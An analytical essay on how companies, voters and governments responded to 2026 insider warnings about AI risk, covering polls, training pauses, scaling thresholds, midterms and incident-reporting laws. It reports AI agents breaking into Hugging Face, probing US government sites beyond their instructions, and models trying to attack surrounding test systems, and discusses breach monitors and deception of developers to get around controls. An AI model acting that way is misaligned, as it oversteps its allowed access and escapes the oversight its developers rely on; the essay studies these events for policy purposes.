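The September warnings reached a huge audience, and by early December 2026 companies and governments had had three months to respond. The writer Claire Berlinski called the affair "a minor social media brouhaha" that would "have no effect where it matters, that's to say, in Congress" (quoted in Josh of Arc, 2026, *What the Hell Happened This Week?*).

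The best evidence for testing her claim is what people did differently. Opinions and promises are not enough to refute it, because a fire alarm has failed if people are worried but stay at their desks.

### Most of the worry came earlier

Americans were worried after the warnings. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of this as a marketing stunt.

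But Americans had been about as worried before. Quinnipiac had already asked one of its questions in March, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) repeats a question from August. Two other pollsters asked about the speed of AI development, one in May for YouGov (2026) and the other in late September for the Associated Press (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

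| View | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | About the same in March (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August (Reuters) | 39% of 1,277 adults, September 17–20 |
| AI is developing too fast | 71%, May 9–11 (YouGov) | 64% of 2,140 adults, September 24–28 (Ortutay and Sanders) |

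The three-point rise in the Reuters poll could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The apparent fall in the last row probably comes from different pollsters and wording. None of the three comparisons shows a jump in September.

Over a longer period, opinion did change, but mainly on one side of politics. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how worried they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. A year later, according to MarketingProfs, this had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, and in 2025 YouGov found it rising again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If both groups had accepted the same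 sign of danger, concern should have risen in both.

People can also say that AI may kill everyone without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on June 3. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of these beliefs may not be very firm. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, yet 61% in the same poll thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence.

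Worries about jobs had also been growing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In March, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found a smaller rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) discusses a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. So a politician who responded to public anger about AI in the fall of 2026 was not necessarily responding to Coxon.

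### Pauses, promises and new models

OpenAI stopped some of its training before Coxon resigned. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause on August 18, and the Associated Press dates the first halt to July. By September 9, according to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. Nolan thinks they did this partly in response to growing concern, including the July employee statement. The statement may have contributed, but the break-ins alone gave the companies an obvious reason to stop and investigate.

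The pause was partial. On August 28, ten days after the ABC report, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

Amodei's plan to pace AI development is the most plausible example of a response to Coxon. He published it four days after the resignation, though he may have been working on it already. Landymore describes it as a call for the top American companies to cooperate on slowing down, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed. The plan was still a promise, and a limited one, since Amodei had said pacing did not mean halting training.

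OpenAI paused again two weeks later. On September 25, it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company stopped training its latest models within hours. It said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. By then, lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, which may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI had reacted in much the same way to the Hugging Face break-in, before the September warnings, so the new incident is enough to explain the pause.

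These pauses were real changes in conduct, and they show that a company can stop alone when it has a specific fault to fix and expects to restart soon. They did not stop the companies from releasing better models, though they may have delayed them. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in the past year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, November 6, 2026). Most of that year came before the warnings, so the estimate is better evidence of what a slowdown would have to overcome than of whether one had begun.

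Anthropic also went ahead with the stock market listing it had filed for in June. On November 19, according to the Associated Press, it offered about $81 billion of shares, the largest such sale on record. The warnings evidently did not deter investors.

AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network wants binding rules for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, whose network argues that regulation helps China and protects established companies. Altman's endorsement of a slowdown looks less impressive given Brockman's donation.

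### Washington's response

The signers of the July statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Nobody in the Trump administration appears to have answered them directly. The administration came closest in late September, when President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead.

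Some members of Congress responded directly to the insiders. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Chris Van Hollen told anyone who still denied the risks to read Coxon's posts, and called for mandatory safeguards, testing, and talks with China before and during Xi's visit. Representative Chris Deluzio shared Hubinger's post and called superintelligence an emergency. These public commitments required little sacrifice from either of them.

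Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The warnings may have won the bill attention, but Sanders was already interested. He had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

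### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3. Observers disagree about how much AI contributed. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), emphasized how prominent AI had become, with candidates of both parties campaigning on jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* says Democrats won at least partly because voters were anxious about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

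In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter can call several issues major factors. The record of Public First's network is more informative because the network supported candidates in both parties. The Democrats it supported won, and the Republicans mostly lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, those Republicans should have done better, so Hashim is probably right.

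Voters went against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, many of which banned or halted construction. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also names opposition to data centers as a force in key races. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on building could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

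Blocking data centers could slow AI development more than anything the insiders achieved, since companies need them to train their models. But most Americans already opposed data centers months before Coxon resigned, and electricity prices were a major reason. Residents who block a data center over their electricity bills may not care whether the company builds it elsewhere.

Hashim thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. That would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override him. On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats can't wait until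 2028 to deliver.

### Lawsuits and investigations

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents.

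These are the most forceful official responses so far, and the incidents explain them much better than the warnings do. A prosecutor can sue a company over a break-in, but not over its employees' fears. The Commission also had new powers to use, because it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models since August. The insiders may have increased the political pressure to act, but nobody has shown that they did.

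Berlinski's forecast therefore looks half right. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the warnings, and Trump had refused to slow anything down. But "minor" was the wrong description, because senior figures in industry and politics responded quickly. It is also too early to judge what Congress will do. Federal rules on recombinant DNA took nearly three years from the first published letter, and the new Congress does not meet until January.

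### The fear of stopping alone

Two rival companies may both keep trying to build superintelligence even if everyone at them is frightened and knows that the others are too. Suppose one company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first and a 30% chance if its less careful rival does. If both carry on, each is equally likely to build it first, so the risk is 20%, compared with 2% if both stop.

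| | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 2% | 30% |
| Company carries on | 10% | 20% |

The company should stop if its rival will, and otherwise carry on. If the probability that the rival stops is p, the risk is 2p + 30(1 − p) if the company stops and 10p + 20(1 − p) if it carries on. Stopping is safer only if p is above 10/18, or about 56%.

If new warnings convince the company that all of these risks are twice as high, every number in the table doubles, but the company still has to be 56% sure that its rival will stop. Greater fear therefore doesn't make it easier to stop. A way to check that the rival had stopped would help by raising p, and this is roughly what the July signers asked governments to develop.

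It also matters that the company believes it is safer than its rival. If it thought the risk was 20% whoever won, stopping would be safer as long as there was any chance that the rival would stop too. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as locked in a race because they trust no competitor to be as responsible, which fits a company that believes it is safer. Trump's remark about China follows similar reasoning, though he was defending a lead and not a safety record. The example leaves out profits, which give companies another reason to continue.

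In March, protesters in San Francisco called on the chief executives of AI companies to commit to pausing AI development if everyone else did. According to Transformer, the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

### Nobody agrees where the exit is

Everyone knows to go outside when a fire alarm rings, but there is no equally clear response to concern about AI. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% of people wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. More than three-quarters therefore wanted companies to stop or slow down, but neither option had a majority. In the Politico poll, 48% supported an outright pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published two days later, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

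Party differences make agreement harder. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favored a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

People who want to restrain AI companies also disagree about what the danger is. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Gage describes a group of campaigners, the AI populists, who see the problem as control of AI rather than the technology itself. A law that broke up the largest companies might satisfy them but leave several smaller companies racing toward superintelligence. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to split over what to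 do, because many different kinds of Democrat won in November.

Before the September warnings, campaigners were arguing about whether to ally with people who had other complaints. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would bring hundreds of people to a protest, but conversations about extinction would not. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a movement built on those issues would drop extinction risk altogether. The midterms gave some support to both views, since data centers brought out the votes but the measures that passed did nothing to make the models safer.

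The public comes closest to a shared demand on independent safety standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet them, even if this slowed development. Supporters would still have to agree on what the standards should require, who would test the models, and what a company must do when its model fails.

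## Can an alarm be arranged in advance?

Building owners settle questions like these before there is a fire. Grace stresses that people build fire alarms, and suggests that AI lacks one only because nobody has built it. She wants people who worry about AI to choose a measurable sign before anyone has a reason to dispute it, get respected people to agree on what precautions to take if it appears, and keep publishing how far away the sign is.

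Some of her other remedies are for individual experts. Researchers can say in advance what would make them act, so that they notice if their standards slip. Suppose a researcher had told two friends in January 2026 that she would speak up if an AI system broke into another company without being told to. In July she could still have blamed a badly built test, but she would have had to explain herself to them.

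Grace also suggests giving someone in each company the authority to make colleagues stop a project, like a fire warden in a yellow vest. She recommends collecting evidence, such as a survey of researchers, that worried people can cite instead of their own fear. She also recommends small groups. If an auditorium full of people were split into a hundred rooms of five, some groups would probably manage to leave, and others might see them go.

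Small groups and citable evidence mainly help with embarrassment, and AI researchers already have a good deal of both. They have been able to cite a median survey estimate of 5% since 2016, and Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic discussed their fears openly with one another. Triggers and wardens look more promising because they could also deal with cost, if somebody agrees in advance to bear it.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

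In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

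OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, the company may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Anthropic hoped its thresholds would also alert everyone else. It meant to use the evidence from each one to persuade other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). It expected the world to see the dangers clearly by the time its models reached the highest thresholds.

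Both companies have acted on their thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards, which mostly block help with chemical and biological weapons. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

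The delay seems to have helped. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But we can't credit the threshold with all of the improvement, because OpenAI was also repairing its defenses after the break-in.

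One of those repairs works much like a fire alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, so nobody has to argue for it. In June, before this change, staff on call had looked at an alert and let the test continue.

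### Promises that changed

Both companies also loosened their promises as their models improved. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's changes, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its own changes.

| Earlier promise | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would release nothing above "medium risk" | In April 2025, it said it might release a "high risk" model with precautions, and would consider a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar |
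| Anthropic's third-level security had to cover all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | In May 2025, the same month it turned on those safeguards, it excluded other sophisticated insiders too |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | In February 2026, it dropped this promise, though it remains free to pause |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February change. The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had added safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak case for asking others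 to do the same.

It also argued that one company could not meet the strictest standards alone, and that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. This fear of stopping alone keeps rival developers racing.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, is less critical and concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. But GovAI worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Its point about honesty is fair, but it implies that the original alarm was never going to stop much. Anthropic kept its easier promises and changed the more demanding ones before it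 had to act on them.

The next threshold was for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach it if AI made two years of progress happen in one, or if the company expected it to. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speedup of less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

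On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The filing came five days after METR's review. This was the development that the July signers had worried about, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it.

Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and complete records of important development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. These precautions are useful, but none requires the company to slow down. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

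### Duties to report an accident

A legal duty to report takes part of the decision away from the company. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

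The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the act gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

An employee who files such a report doesn't have to seem frightened, because she is only following the law. Grace recommends giving cautious people this sort of excuse. Companies have also had to decide in advance who will do what. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to match the Californian and European rules, includes steps for investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders.

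The Hugging Face break-in shows how much such a duty depends on definitions. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, but not an escape from the test, so it is arguable whether this exclusion applies. The European code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may apply.

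These reports also go to officials, not the public. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. A regulator who receives similar reports from three companies may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. But the researchers at those companies would not learn what their colleagues elsewhere had seen, so the reports would not create common knowledge. And most of the duties apply only once something has gone wrong.

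### Signing only if others sign

Ruth, Omar and Lena, the three worried researchers, would each gain 2 if all of them signed a warning and lose 8 by signing if either of the others didn't, so each had to be more than 80% sure that the other two would sign. Suppose a lawyer they trust collects the signatures and publishes them only if she has all three. If Ruth signs and Omar doesn't, Ruth now gets 0 instead of −8. Her expected payoff from signing is 2p, where p is the chance that both of the others sign, so signing is worthwhile if there is any chance that they will.

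But the lawyer has to keep the secret. If there is a 5% chance that an incomplete list leaks, Ruth's expected payoff is 2p − 0.05 × 8 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 17%. That threshold is still much easier to reach than 80%.

A conditional pledge can also start a wave in a group that would otherwise stay quiet. In the laboratory of 100 where thresholds averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 12, only four people ever spoke, but about 31 would speak alongside 19 others. If a pledge promised to publish the names only once it had 20, those 31 could all sign safely, and publishing their names would then lead nearly everyone else to speak. A target of five would fail, because only four people would speak alongside four others. An organizer who guesses at the target may therefore get nothing.

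Pledges to do something later are harder to enforce. In 2001, a group of American libertarians started the Free State Project, whose supporters promised to move to one state within five years of the 20,000th signature. The project got that signature in February 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 people had moved to New Hampshire, the chosen state. A pledge to publish a warning doesn't have this weakness, because the organizer already holds the signatures.

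*Pacing the Frontier* released its first 1,171 names together, which gave signers some of the same protection. Its website does not say whether anyone could sign on the condition that others did.

Companies can make conditional promises too. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic says it aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. In the earlier example of two rivals, a promise like this avoids the worst outcome, a 30% risk of catastrophe, because the company stops only if its rival does. But the company must be able to check what its rival is doing, and nobody has yet built a reliable way to do that.

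*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has called for thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass, and people need to settle both in advance.

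### Asking insiders about one another

A regular anonymous survey would not require anyone to speak out first. Twice a year, an independent body could ask staff at each leading company how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how they think their colleagues will answer, then publish both results.

Suppose 60% of a company's researchers put the risk above 10%, but they guess, on average, that only 25% of their colleagues do. That would be pluralistic ignorance, and publishing both numbers would do much to end it. Finding that few researchers are privately worried would be just as useful, because it would suggest that the insiders who spoke out in September were unusual.

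Nobody has yet published such a survey of staff at the leading companies. The best evidence that this design can change behavior comes from a Saudi study published in 2020 by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues. They found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, and that most underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

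Signing up for a service is easier than criticizing an employer, so the effect on AI researchers might be smaller. Worried people may also be more eager to answer the survey, and a company could discourage its staff from taking part. The results for a team of six could reveal who said what, so the organizers would have to withhold them.

Surveying experts on a fixed schedule would help, because a survey that appeared only after a scare would look like part of a campaign. Repeating the same questions would also show whether experts were growing more worried or just more willing to admit it. In the second case, their private answers would stay level while public warnings increased.

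### The alarm of January 30, 2020

The World Health Organization has the kind of alarm that AI lacks. Under rules that nearly every country has accepted, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020, but a week later it recommended a declaration, and the director-general made one on January 30. At the time, there were fewer than 100 known cases and no known deaths outside China.

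Most governments did little for weeks. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a "lost month". Italy declared a national emergency on January 31 and stopped flights from China, but locked down its first towns only in late February and the whole country in March. The United States restricted travel from China within days, but did not declare a national emergency until March 13. The WHO had begun calling the outbreak a pandemic two days earlier, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Unlike the January declaration, the word "pandemic" had no legal force, but many people remember it as the real alarm.

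The declaration did much of what Yudkowsky thought an alarm should do. It was public, it came from a recognized authority, and any health minister could cite it without seeming nervous. But it didn't call for any specific action that governments had already agreed to take. The WHO's recommendations were not binding, and at that point the WHO advised against restricting travel. Each government still had to decide whether to disrupt its own economy over a disease that had hardly reached it.

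South Korea did better, and began mass testing in February. It had changed its laws and procedures after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, so officials knew what to do when cases appeared. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, a month before the declaration. Their preparations seem to have mattered more than the alarm, although recent memories of a deadly outbreak also made people in both places take the threat seriously.

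### False alarms and the people who pay for them

The WHO had declared an emergency before, over swine flu in 2009, and the disease turned out to be milder than many had feared. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, later complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. In January 2020, the WHO's committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, because it could only recommend a full emergency or none.

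It makes sense to obey a building's alarm even if it is wrong nearly every time, because leaving takes only a few minutes. Suppose that one AI alert in fifty is real, and that ignoring a real one does 1,000 times as much harm as a one-day pause. On average, responding to an alert then prevents as much harm as 20 days of pausing would cause. A one-day pause is worthwhile, but a two-month pause does three times as much harm as it prevents. Weak evidence should therefore trigger a short stop and an investigation, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, and a longer stop should follow only if the investigation supports it. The calculation is less helpful for extinction, because the harm is so large that the answer depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can agree on.

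Moving a threshold is sometimes justified, since a company should replace a test that turns out not to measure danger. The change is more suspicious if it comes just as a model reaches the threshold, or if the company makes it because of what competitors are doing. Anthropic's reasons for its change in February 2026 included both the weakness of its tests and the behavior of its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds in it. The revision may make the framework stricter, but the timing is awkward. SB 53 provides a modest check by requiring the largest developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days.

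A bigger problem is that the people who decide whether a company has crossed its own threshold also stand to lose if it has. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence was good enough, then for years judged the evidence inadequate. NASA waived its own restriction before each shuttle flight. A company can also reorganize the team that assesses its risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

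Outside reviewers have less reason to ignore problems. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But METR depends on companies for access and has no power to stop anything. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from METR's November review. Similarly, the WHO could sound an alarm in 2020 but couldn't make governments act.

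A fire marshal can inspect a building and close it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, which might give an American agency similar authority over AI. What the law covered would matter as much as how strict it was, because requiring approval before release would not have stopped the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.
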